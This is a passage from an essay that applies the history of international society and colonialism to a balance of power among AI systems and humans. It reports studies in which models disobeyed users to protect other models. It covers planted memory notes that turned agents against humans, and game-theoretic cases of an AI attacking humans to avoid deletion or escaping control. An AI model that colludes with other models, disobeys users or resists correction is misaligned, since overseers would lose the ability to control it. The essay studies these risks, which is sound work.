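Guy Fiti Sinclair, an Auckland legal scholar who reviewed Bartelson's book in January 2026 in *Is Another World Possible?*, objects that Bartelson leaves out colonial violence and resistance to it, so that European ideas seem to spread by themselves. The chapter on the mandates period stops in 1919, before the people under mandate began to use the system against their rulers. Bartelson also writes that international recognition "came relatively cheap" in the post-war years, but Algerians fought France for nearly eight years before it recognized their independence in 1962, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people.

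Bartelson made this choice to avoid describing sovereignty as something that Europeans simply imposed, and to show non-European leaders adapting ideas for their own purposes. But Sinclair finds that non-Europeans barely appear in Bartelson's account before the twentieth century, apart from a few pages on Simón Bolívar and the Spanish American independence movements. He also notes that Bartelson discusses colonized peoples in passive terms and says that they "sleepwalk" into nation-states. So although Bartelson set out to show that Eurocentrism was itself a European invention, he ended up crediting Europeans with almost everything.

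Sinclair also thinks Bartelson's idea of empire is too loose. It rests on features such as a claim to be universal and a tolerance of different cultures, and Bartelson never says who benefits. This is a serious weakness because, if every state lives under the same empire, the word no longer distinguishes Hyderabad under British supremacy from Sweden in the United Nations. Bartelson is more convincing on a narrower point, that independence could leave people with new rulers who governed through borders and ideas inherited from the old ones.

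### Can anyone write Europe's dominance out?

Historians who remove Europe from the centre before 1800 still have to explain its dominance in the late nineteenth century. Hobson had argued that Europe's rise owed a great deal to Asian inventions and ideas. According to Kuru, the sociologist Michael Mann rejected Hobson's history in 2006 because European powers had been dominant in the late nineteenth century, but was careful to reject Eurocentric accounts as well.

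A world history textbook from Macmillan discusses how to avoid Eurocentrism when Europeans really were at the centre of events. Its section *Countering Eurocentrism* answers in part that Asians and Africans kept pursuing their own interests under oppressive conditions and changed whatever they borrowed. Nationalism, for example, began in Europe, but people throughout Asia and Africa turned it against European rule.

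This is the right approach, because European dominance is a fact about who could coerce whom at a particular time, and it does not imply that Europeans alone made it possible or that their victims were inferior. About two-thirds of Britain's soldiers in India in 1914 were Indian, as were most of the lower officials and all of the ordinary taxpayers who financed the government. A history of British rule would be false if it left out either British power or the Indians on whom that power depended.

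The newer histories also do not yet form a single alternative. In *Radicalising Global IR*, Duzgun (2022) argues that critics of Eurocentrism in one branch of the field have produced a powerful critique but no clear replacement, partly because they read capitalism back into earlier centuries. The histories discussed here disagree about the main question. Buzan and Lawson see a sharp break in the nineteenth century, Reus-Smit and Dunne stress interaction over five centuries, and Bartelson denies that there was ever a clean transition from empire to states.

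### Which claims of 1984 survive?

The claim that the world first had a single political system in the late nineteenth century has held up well. Phillips, Sharman and Zarakol describe earlier orders that were large and sophisticated, but none covered the world. Buzan and Lawson explain the change better than Bull and Watson did. Recent historians have strengthened the claim that European expansion and European international society shaped each other, and their main complaint is that Bull and Watson did not follow it through.

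Bull was right that there was no worldwide society in the eighteenth century, but Pitts's evidence on the Ottomans shows that he was wrong if he meant that no society had both European and Asian members. European governments developed resident embassies and great-power congresses largely among themselves, but the doctrine of sovereignty owes part of its modern form to disputes over colonies, even if Anghie overstates how much.

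The idea of one society that grew by admitting new members describes Siam and Japan reasonably well. It fails as a history of the whole world, because most of the governments on Butcher and Griffiths's list for 1820 disappeared before they could be admitted. A world history also needs to include Keene's second pattern.

The 1984 account is weakest in explaining what membership meant. Japan qualified for membership, but its people were still denied equal treatment, and it learned to coerce as well as to cooperate.

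Bull and Watson's explanation of why new states kept sovereignty holds up better than Bartelson's. Jamaican voters deliberately chose to leave a federation in 1961, and African governments debated Nkrumah's plan before turning it down. But the claim that decolonization replaced hierarchy with equality is true of only some of the law. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, but gives five of them permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto. None of the five is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

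## What would each reading predict for a balance of power among AI systems?

Some writers on AI hope that humans would be safer among several superintelligent systems than under one, because the rivals would hold one another in check. These systems would be far more capable than people and pursue their own goals, and nobody could simply switch them off. The hope rests on an idea similar to Bull's view that a balance of power stopped any one state from dictating to the rest. But the European balance protected some peoples far better than others, so humans' safety would depend heavily on which of those peoples they resembled.

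### The case for several systems

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the hope that humans would do better with several superintelligences than with one. They call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do. Suppose each new system has a one in ten chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one system wins, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, but if a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Even if few are, humans might have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states often do.

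How much this helps depends on how many aligned systems humans need. If each of three systems has an independent one-in-ten chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 27 per cent, but the chance that two or more are is under 3 per cent. Three systems are therefore better than one if humans need only one aligned system, and worse if they need a majority. Assuming independence is also generous, because companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text. If one system turned out badly, the others probably would too.

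Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether several systems would survive long enough to balance one another. The first powerful system would have a reason to disable its rivals early. In their model, it succeeds if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. A rival that is 60 time units behind and faces an attack lasting 6 almost certainly loses. A rival that is 15 behind, needs 3 to prepare and faces an attack lasting 30 almost certainly survives. When they assume that the lag is probably months and the attack takes days, they find a chance of at least 92 per cent that a single system wins. A balance therefore requires a close race, or an attack that is slow and difficult. If the race is close, even a leader that could beat each rival separately might lose to all of them together, as Napoleon eventually did.

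They accept that long wars among AI systems could kill humans as bystanders, and they prefer several systems only if such wars are rare. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay that also leans toward several systems, lists further dangers, including the spread of tools for making biological weapons. It weighs these dangers against the risk that a single controller would make its own values permanent. Competition could also weaken the friendly systems, because a system that spends resources on humans grows more slowly than one that does not.

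The most direct objection is that rival systems might cooperate against humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes this argument in its title. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers a "balance of power" strategy, in which humans play the systems off against one another, and adds that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilize the arrangement.

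### What rivalry adds

The economist Henry Thompson has worked out how competition might restrain systems that care nothing for people. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a system that wants zinc, which humans produce, and that no government is strong enough to punish. It can take everything at once and gain S. People then move what they can to a rival's territory, and the system gets only a small amount, s, in every later period. Or it can skim a moderate amount, T, in every period. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, skimming pays when

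δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the system skims if δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a system that can live indefinitely to be patient enough to skim, and calls the result a "market for theft".

This protection fails if people cannot leave or if the systems collude. Thompson then expects a dominant system to tax people instead of ruining them, since ruined people produce little. The condition for restraint is the same inequality, but s is now what the system can take from people who have lost their reason to work. Thompson thinks humans would do worse without rival systems, but in this model restraint depends mostly on the dominant system's patience.

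The system also has to want something that people produce. For example, the Dutch wanted crops from Java, so they left its farmers on the land and its rulers in place. In Australia the British wanted the land itself, and settlers drove out or killed many of the people living on it. An AI system that wanted sites for power stations and data centres would have less reason than the Dutch to keep the inhabitants productive.

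### Who would be in whose place?

Nobody appears to have applied Bull's or Keene's work to AI systems as members of an order. *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (Ndzendze and Marwala, 2023) uses the English School to explain how blocs of states compete over AI, but it still treats states as the members. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the expansion account and the dual-order thesis, and they depend on which actors are assigned to which roles in those accounts.

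#### AI systems as the European powers, humans as the colonized

Several writers already use this comparison, though without drawing on Bull or Keene. Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, describes AI as a fleet nearing the shore and humans as no safer than the Aztecs were. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the British colonization of Australia to illustrate how a stronger society can take over land and institutions until the original inhabitants' views no longer matter politically. Carvalho (2025) describes an economic collapse rather than an invasion. In his worst case, AI concentrates the economy and destroys democratic institutions, and he considers colonialism's effect on indigenous cultures the closest precedent.

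On the expansion account, the AI systems would first settle rules among themselves, perhaps about sharing computing power or not tampering with one another's code. They would later extend these rules to humans they judged to have met their standard, which might require human governments to keep a promise after an election or to answer a proposal within seconds. Japan met the European states' standard partly by acquiring the same kinds of power they had, which humans might be unable to do. Even on this more hopeful reading, people could therefore expect little unless they kept some means of retaliating.

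The dual-order thesis predicts that the AI systems would tolerate one another's different goals but try to improve humans. They would take over some powers of government, such as air defence or the money supply, and leave parliaments and elections in place. People might become richer and healthier. The systems' agreements might include duties toward humans, but no human could enforce those duties, just as no African government could enforce the promises made at the Berlin Conference.

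The two predictions could look alike for years, but they would differ on consent. If the expansion account is right, agreements among AI systems that affect humans should increasingly require human consent. If Keene's pattern holds, the systems would go on deciding without humans and would have a settled doctrine explaining why.

The comparison fits the origins of AI systems badly. Europeans arrived in the Americas with weapons and institutions that the people they conquered had no part in creating, whereas humans build AI systems, own the machines they run on and supply most of the writing they learn from.

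#### Humans as the existing society, AI systems as applicants

Here human institutions set the test for admission. The expansion account predicts that AI systems would gain limited standing at first, such as the ability to hold property or make contracts, and more as they proved reliable. They would accept human rules because the rules were useful to them. Bull and Watson gave the same explanation for why new states kept sovereignty. Thompson's simplest case supports this prediction as long as humans are strong enough to punish theft. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, even a system indifferent to human welfare does better by trading than by stealing.

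Under the dual-order thesis, humans would practice mutual restraint only among themselves and treat AI systems as wards. They would train, monitor and correct the systems, and might keep finding reasons why none was ready for more freedom. Whether that would be unjust depends on whether the systems have interests of their own, which cannot be settled from either reading. If Suzuki is right about Japan, the systems would also learn from this treatment how members behave toward those they consider unready.

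Applicants can also become more powerful than their hosts. The East India Company, which had begged a Mughal emperor's pardon in 1690, defeated a later emperor, Shah Alam II, in 1764. The next year he granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal. On paper the Company was still his servant, and it struck coins in his name until 1835. Anyone judging from the documents alone could have missed when the Company became the ruler. Humans could make the same mistake if they relied on the legal status of AI systems to judge who was in charge.

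#### States with advanced AI as the powers, other states as the outsiders

In this version, AI systems are instruments and there are humans on both sides. It needs the fewest new assumptions, because Bull and Keene were both writing about governments.

The expansion account predicts that the leading states would agree on rules for testing AI and reporting accidents, and that others would join as they built up their own expertise. The dual-order thesis predicts that the leading states would restrain one another while deciding who else could have advanced chips, on what conditions and under whose inspection. They could then make "safe use" a test for access, as European states once made the "standard of civilization" a test for equal treatment.

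Ndzendze and Marwala see blocs already forming, with the United States seeking exclusive cooperation among its allies while China and Russia build their own AI realms. This suggests two or more regional societies rather than one that gradually admits everyone. Lobo adds that AI companies already send data work to poorly paid people in countries such as Kenya and Colombia.

Both readings assume that there are several powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy. If the system escaped human control, it could end up at the top of that hierarchy. A balance of power would then protect nobody, and Watson's category of empire would be a better guide than either reading.

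### An illustration with numbers

In this illustration, three AI powers, A, B and C, each have a strength of 10, and an outsider, which could be humanity or a weaker state, has 6. Strength here means whatever wins conflicts, and a conqueror loses nothing by fighting.

| What happens | A | B | C | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes anything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| A takes everything | 16 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
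| All three divide it equally | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| A and B divide it without C | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 |

If A takes everything, B and C each face a neighbour that is 60 per cent stronger. Together they have 20 against A's 16, so they have a reason and the means to stop A. People who expect rivalry to protect humans have this case in mind.

If each power takes 2, none gains on the others, so none has a reason to object. The balance has worked perfectly, but the outsider has lost everything. The partitions of Poland followed this logic, and the dual-order thesis would predict this outcome. If A and B leave C out, C has a reason to object but cannot win against their combined 26, so its best move may be to demand a share.

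An equal division requires the powers to agree on what counts as equal and to trust one another to take no more than their share. At the Congress of Vienna, a statistical commission counted the inhabitants of the territories to be shared out. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so rivals may disagree about how strong each one is. That would make a peaceful division harder and a war by miscalculation more likely. Other features of AI might make a division easier. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes programs that can read one another's code and so cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. The essay presents this ability as a benefit, but it would also let the three powers check that none meant to take more than 2.

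The protection also weakens as the powers grow. If each has 100 and the outsider still has 6, a power that takes all of it ends up with 106, and its rivals might not think so small a gain worth a fight. The gain would also be less tempting, but a power that wanted the outsider's land for another reason would meet little opposition.

### Siam between two empires

Siam is the usual example of an outsider that survived because two empires were rivals. By the 1890s Britain held Burma to its west and France held Vietnam and Cambodia to its east. In July 1893 French gunboats fought their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya river and anchored at Bangkok. The Siamese government hoped for British help, but the British foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, advised it to settle. Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong, which covered most of present-day Laos.

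Neither Britain nor France wanted the other in central Siam. In January 1896 they agreed that neither would send troops into the Chao Phraya basin without the other's consent. Siam was not a party to the agreement, which did not protect its outer territories. In 1907 it ceded three western Cambodian provinces to France, and in 1909 it transferred its rights over four Malay states to Britain. In the terms of the example, each neighbour took something from the edges and left the middle alone. The Malay rulers, who had been paying tribute to Siam, had no say in the transfer.

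King Chulalongkorn's government reorganised its administration and hired as general adviser Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian lawyer who had helped to found the Institut de droit international. This fits the expansion account, since Siam was working to look like a civilized state. But the agreement of 1896 was about keeping the British and French empires apart, not about Siam's progress. Burma shows how much depended on position. In 1885 its king, Thibaw, signed a treaty with France. Britain, which feared French influence there, invaded that November and annexed what remained of his kingdom, and France did not intervene.

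Humans would be in Siam's position only if they separated two AI systems that both preferred keeping a buffer between them to taking a share of what humans had. Territory can be a buffer between armies, but it is much less clear what could be one between systems that can reach each other over a network.

### An outsider that is useful as an ally

Suppose next that the three powers fear one another and that the outsider will join whichever of them is attacked. If A attacks B while C stays out, B and the outsider have 16 units against A's 10. If the powers had divided the outsider, A and B would have had 12 each. A power that fears attack more than it wants two extra units should therefore leave the outsider independent, but a power planning an attack should remove the outsider first, which is roughly how Britain reasoned about Burma.

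This is the best case for the coalitions that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have in mind, and the expansion account has a good example. The Ottoman Empire won its partial membership in 1856 after fighting beside Britain and France against Russia. But in 1878, Britain promised to defend the sultan's Asian lands against Russia only in return for the right to occupy and administer Cyprus.

An ally can also lose its standing when the rivalry that created it ends. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy bargained with both Britain and France in North America for decades. Once France had lost Canada, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts that had sustained Britain's alliances with Native nations. In its 1783 peace treaty with the United States, Britain gave up its claim to lands south of the Great Lakes, including the homelands of Native nations that had fought on its side,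 without mentioning those nations.

Humans would also need the AI powers to keep their promises. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems, in which neither side can rely on the other to honour a deal later, are especially likely between AIs and humans. If AI systems could verify one another's promises but humans could not, the AI powers would find it easier to make deals with one another than with humans. Humans would then have to offer the powers something they could not get by dividing up human resources.

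### A power that cares

Finally, suppose A cares about the outsider and refuses to take a share. B and C can still take 3 each, which leaves A with 10 and each of them with 13. If A fights alongside the outsider, they have 16 against B and C's 20, so A needs to win over B or C, perhaps by giving up something of its own. If A instead takes the outsider under its protection and directs its strength, A controls 16. To B and C this looks exactly like A taking everything, so they have the same reason to resist. One aligned system among several might not be able to save humans without alarming the others.

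A would also leave decisions to the outsider if it valued the outsider's independence, but if it valued only the outsider's welfare, it might govern the outsider for the outsider's good, as European governments said they were doing. Lobo raises this problem about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He points to the boarding schools in Canada and Australia, which harmed Indigenous children in the name of helping them.

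Three Tswana rulers, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, faced this choice in 1895, when Britain was planning to hand their lands, in what is now Botswana, to Cecil Rhodes's chartered company. They toured Britain with the support of missionaries, and public sympathy helped them persuade the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, to keep them under the Crown. They gave up a strip of land for Rhodes's railway and kept much of their authority over their own people, but British officials had the final say until Botswana's independence in the 1960s.

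## Which reading fits what is known about AI systems?

Nobody can check these predictions directly, because no group of independent AI systems is balancing power. But the history suggests what to look for. Members of the old international society wrote and enforced the rules, and treated one another better than they treated outsiders. They could often act without outsiders' consent, and they kept their promises mainly to those who could punish a breach. Each of these points has a counterpart in how AI systems and humans deal with each other today.

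### Who makes and enforces the rules

At present humans are the members and AI systems are the outsiders. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, with no legal rights or duties. A system cannot own anything, sue anyone or lawfully refuse a change to its goals, so company leaders make essentially all the decisions about it.

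The international relations scholar Toni Erskine reaches a similar view from ethics in *AI and the future of IR* (2024), where she calls AI systems "the tools of the individual human and state actors that employ them". To bear duties of its own, a machine would have to reflect on its actions and their likely results, evaluate its reasons and act on that judgement. She thought no machine could yet do this, but that people should reassess this as the technology developed. Her test is much clearer than the standard of civilization, although the existing members would still decide who meets it.

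Humans also control the hardware. Carvalho noted in January 2025 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 92 per cent of the world's advanced processors, and that only one firm, in the Netherlands, made the machines that print them. The people who control these factories can limit how many AI systems run.

Keene's dual-order thesis describes the present fairly well, with humans on the civilizing side. People recognize legal rights in one another, but they train, test and correct AI systems for purposes the systems had no part in choosing. People who fear AI imagine the reverse arrangement, so they need evidence about how AI systems would behave with power over humans.

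### Do AI systems favour one another?

Some of that evidence comes from experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed five models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to recommend. The pairs covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models saw each pair in both orders, because some tend to pick whichever description they read first. Human judges chose from similar pairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written each description.

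| Item described | Writer | Humans choosing the model's text | Models choosing the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human figures matter because model-written text might simply be better. The models preferred it far more often than people did for products, but there was no difference for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only 13 people judged the items, six for each kind, and the models are now old.

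Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 trials to see whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The models favoured their own by about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a five-point difference. GPT-4's product descriptions won between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, whichever model was choosing. The five models therefore did not behave like rival powers, each favouring its own side.

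The models' shared preference is weak evidence of solidarity, because nobody told them who had written the texts. They were responding to a style, which a person can acquire by paying for a model to rewrite an advertisement, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". In this respect the preference resembles the standard of civilization more than a racial bar, since an outsider can gain entry by adopting the members' manners. Laurito and colleagues also consider a more speculative future in which AI agents do much of the buying and selling, and the same preference gradually pushes humans out of the market.

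Employers who use models to screen job applications may already be applying such a test. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied whether models favour résumés that resemble their own output. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across major models, even after controlling for quality. The models also preferred résumés they had written to those written by other models, which conflicts with Żatuchin's result. The two studies used different tasks, so whether models prefer their own text may depend on the setting.

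Models behave differently when told that the other party is human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly sorted 64 agents, models that act over several steps and remember what has happened, into two groups. They asked each agent to divide points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns. Columns near the middle treated the recipients about equally, and lower-numbered ones favoured the first.

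When the first recipient came from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average choice was column 4.67 if favouritism took twice as much from the other group as the agent's own group gained, and 2.84 if it took half as much. When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between 6.4 and 6.8. So the agents favoured a group that existed only because the researchers had assigned it. But when the researchers said that the other group consisted of humans, the averages were 6.73 and 6.95, and the favouritism disappeared.

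The agents discriminated against other AI agents but not against people, the opposite of what would be expected if AI systems already treated one another as members and humans as outsiders. Wang and colleagues think the models had learned a norm of fairness toward humans that restrained a general tendency to favour their own side. However, no humans took part, and the agents had nothing real to lose by being fair.

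The norm also depended on whether the agents believed the other side was human. When the researchers planted notes in the agents' memories suggesting that it was not, the average in the version where favouritism required the smallest sacrifice fell from 6.95 to 2.82. A simple check on unverified claims about identity largely restored fair treatment, even against a stronger version of the attack. People who deal with AI agents only through text and cannot prove that they are human might lose protection, much as Asian and African governments lost legal standing when Europeans stopped recognizing them.

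In other experiments, reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed their users to protect another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Only solidarity would give humans a reason to worry about AI systems forming a common front, because a general aversion should protect people too. A comparable test with a person at risk would help to distinguish the two explanations.

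### Can AI systems form a society of their own?

Bull's definition of a society requires common rules, and groups of models can produce simple ones without anybody directing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and did not know they belonged to a larger group. In three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

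Agents that always used a different letter could sometimes make everyone else switch. The share of the group needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had been using. This suggests that people, including hostile developers, might be able to influence the customs of a large population of AI agents.

These conventions are like the 1815 rule on ranking ambassadors, because everyone gains from following the same one. A rule against attacking a weaker neighbour is harder to keep, because a power can gain by breaking it. The agents also all ran on identical models, whereas systems from rival companies might have conflicting goals. The experiment shows that AI agents can coordinate, but not that they would restrain themselves, let alone see themselves as bound by common rules.

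### How long would AI systems need people?

Governments have often treated outsiders better when they needed them. During the First World War, India sent more than a million men overseas, and in August 1917 the British government promised the gradual development of self-governing institutions in India. India was still under British rule, but its soldiers' service gave Indian politicians some leverage.

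*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary people could lose this kind of leverage without any AI system attacking them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture has always depended on people to make it and pass it on. This need is one reason these institutions have served human interests, even where nobody designed them to.

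As AI systems become cheaper and better at the work, each company or government has a reason to use them in place of people, and one that refuses may fall behind its rivals. The effects reinforce each other. Companies with few human employees can use their profits to influence governments, and governments that no longer rely on taxing wages have less reason to listen to wage earners. Humanity could lose power this way without anyone deciding that it should, and without a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take international coordination, regulation and better ways of strengthening human influence.

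The Plains Cree in Canada lost their leverage in much this way. They had long sold the Hudson's Bay Company pemmican, a food made from dried bison meat, to feed its boat crews. By 1880 the bison had almost gone from the Canadian prairies, and the government wanted the land for a railway and settlers. The Cree leader Big Bear refused to sign a treaty in 1876 but signed in December 1882, when his people were starving and officials had withheld food to make them move. By then the Cree had nothing left to bargain with, although the treaty took the form of an agreement between two parties.

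Carvalho, an Oxford economist, also thinks the end of mutual dependence is the main danger, but he fears the human owners of AI. He describes the problem as "not AI vs Humans, but rather Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". Factory owners have always needed workers, and military strength has depended partly on population. If machines could replace both workers and soldiers, their owners would have less reason to pay for public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. This fits the version of the comparison in which some people control the AI and others are the outsiders.

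His colonial precedent concerns people who are no longer needed. He argues that they might stop learning skills, because machines would do everything better and few successful people would be left to imitate. Human abilities would then decline, which would make people easier to replace. He presents this as an unlikely worst case and compares it to the cultural alienation and technological disruption that colonized indigenous societies experienced.

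The comparison captures the loss of purpose, but it leaves out much of what destroyed those societies. Epidemics killed many of their people and settlers took their land, while an office worker who loses a job to a machine still has a vote and a legal claim to a pension. Carvalho mentions a milder precedent, the samurai, whose skill with swords became useless against conscripts with rifles. Many became officials, teachers or army officers, and former samurai ran the Meiji government, whereas the Cree had no such hold on the state. This suggests that losing economic usefulness is much more dangerous for people who do not control the government.

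The evidence that competition with machines destroys human skill is mixed, and Carvalho reports examples on both sides. Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, retired after losing to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, saying there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". But other players improved by studying the program's moves, and in 2023 a human beat a leading program by exploiting a weakness.

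The gradual scenarios also need an explanation for why AI would keep improving while societies fell apart. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related scenario by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Chip factories need engineers, reliable electricity and suppliers in many countries. If the economy shrank as much as Carvalho fears, it might stop producing the machines that were replacing people. The scenarios avoid this problem only if AI systems take over the factories before the disruption becomes severe.

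### Would legal rights restrain both sides?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the protections that members have. They would let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and their goals often conflict with the public's. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein also cite nation-states as powerful non-human holders of such rights. Their aim is to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

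The argument starts from a simple game in which humanity and an AI system with its own goals can each attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers show how well each side does.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack, although both would do better in peace. Threatening to punish the AI system does not help, because it already expects humans to delete or reprogram it.

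A promise not to delete the system would not be enough either. Humans would still make it work for them but would leave it with something. The system must get more than 1,000, or it would do better by rebelling, and humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave it alone. Both conditions can be met if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. The promise is also hard to believe, because every improvement in the system's treatment leaves humans worse off, and they may come to fear that it is growing stronger.

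Trade is different because both sides can gain from it. Humans might trade computing time for a cancer treatment, for example, and make another deal the next year. Suppose each year of trade adds 100 to the 3,000 each side gets from peace. After 20 years, peace is worth as much as a successful surprise attack, and after that it is worth more. As in Thompson's model of AI systems that skim from people, the result depends on patience.

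But on these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000, than by waiting, which gets it nothing. Contracts would make peace a stable outcome, but mutual attack would remain stable too, since each side would attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein do not expect a court to enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side could not sue. They present the rights as a foundation for further rules, not as a guarantee.

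The history gives reason to doubt that legal standing protects a party that has become weak. By the 1820s the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and farms that traded with their white neighbours. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia wanted the land, where prospectors had found gold, and the federal government did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to leave for the west, and thousands died. Their contracts, property and court victory did not protect them because they lacked the strength to deter an attack.

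Salib and Goldstein's model assumes that each side can badly hurt the other, which the Cherokee could not do to the United States. Their proposal therefore has the same weakness as Bull and Watson's explanation of why states accept reciprocal rules. It works best when both sides can retaliate, but humans would need it most if they could no longer retaliate against AI systems.

The proposal also depends on whether people would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could let human work keep its value even if AI systems became better at every task. An AI system's time might be so valuable in research that leaving other work to people would be more efficient. Carvalho replies that replacing people could still become more efficient, even in the tasks where they had this advantage.

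The dispute is about how scarce computing power would be. Suppose an AI system can check ten contracts an hour and a person can check one a day. If every computer is busy with more valuable research, somebody will pay a person a good wage to check contracts. But if anyone can run another computer for a dollar an hour, checking a contract costs ten cents, and nobody will pay a person more than ten cents a day to do it. Comparative advantage ensures that some trade remains worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that people earn enough from it to live on.

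Another objection critics raise to extending human rights to machines is that a computer program can copy itself. Checks and balances work among people partly because anyone who wants great power has to recruit others, who may refuse or inform the authorities. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself would not need to recruit anyone, and regulators would have to notice every attempt to expand.

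Copying also makes ordinary law harder to apply. If one copy signs a contract and another breaks it, a court has to decide whether they are the same party. A copy that loses a lawsuit might transfer its money to another copy and then shut itself down. Salib discusses which AI systems should get rights, and how to tell one from another, in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025). Corporations raise some of the same problems because they can set up subsidiaries and move assets among them. Registers and bankruptcy courts deal with this reasonably well, but a corporation acts through people whom a court can question or jail.

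Copies of an AI system might turn against each other if they have different experiences or compete for the same computers, and rival systems would have their own reasons to stop one from multiplying. But this reply relies on a balance of power among AI systems to enforce the rules meant to protect humans. If the dual-order thesis is right, that balance might well restrain the systems only in how they treat one another.

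### Weighing the two readings

Supporters of the expansion account can point out that humans and AI systems start with far more in common than Cortés and Moctezuma did. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including laws, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment treated people fairly without any threat of punishment. Humans also control admission for now, so they could give AI systems limited rights at first and expand them only for those that behaved well.

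This fairness was conditional, which supports the dual-order thesis. The agents treated people well only while they believed they were dealing with people, and European lawyers likewise used classification to decide who had rights. Human writing also contains the arguments Europeans used to justify ruling others for their own good. If AI systems no longer needed human workers or feared human governments, they might find those arguments as useful as the colonial powers did.

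The second case is somewhat stronger as a warning about what could happen if humans became weak, because it does not require AI systems to be hostile or to feel loyalty to one another. But it is not strong evidence that this will happen. Most of the experiments used models weaker than today's, in short games with imaginary stakes, and the preference for model-written text was a matter of style. None of the experiments let independent AI systems from rival companies decide how to treat people who could not retaliate.

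A better experiment would do this on a small scale. Researchers could let agents from several companies choose between dividing a third party's resources and leaving them alone, and vary whether the third party was human and whether it could fight back. If the agents spared humans who could not fight back, that would support the more hopeful reading.

Even then, the agents would work under developers who could retrain them or switch them off. But that subordination may be a poor guide to their later power. In 1750 Europeans paid rent for their forts on the Gold Coast, and in 1874 British troops burned the capital of Asante.
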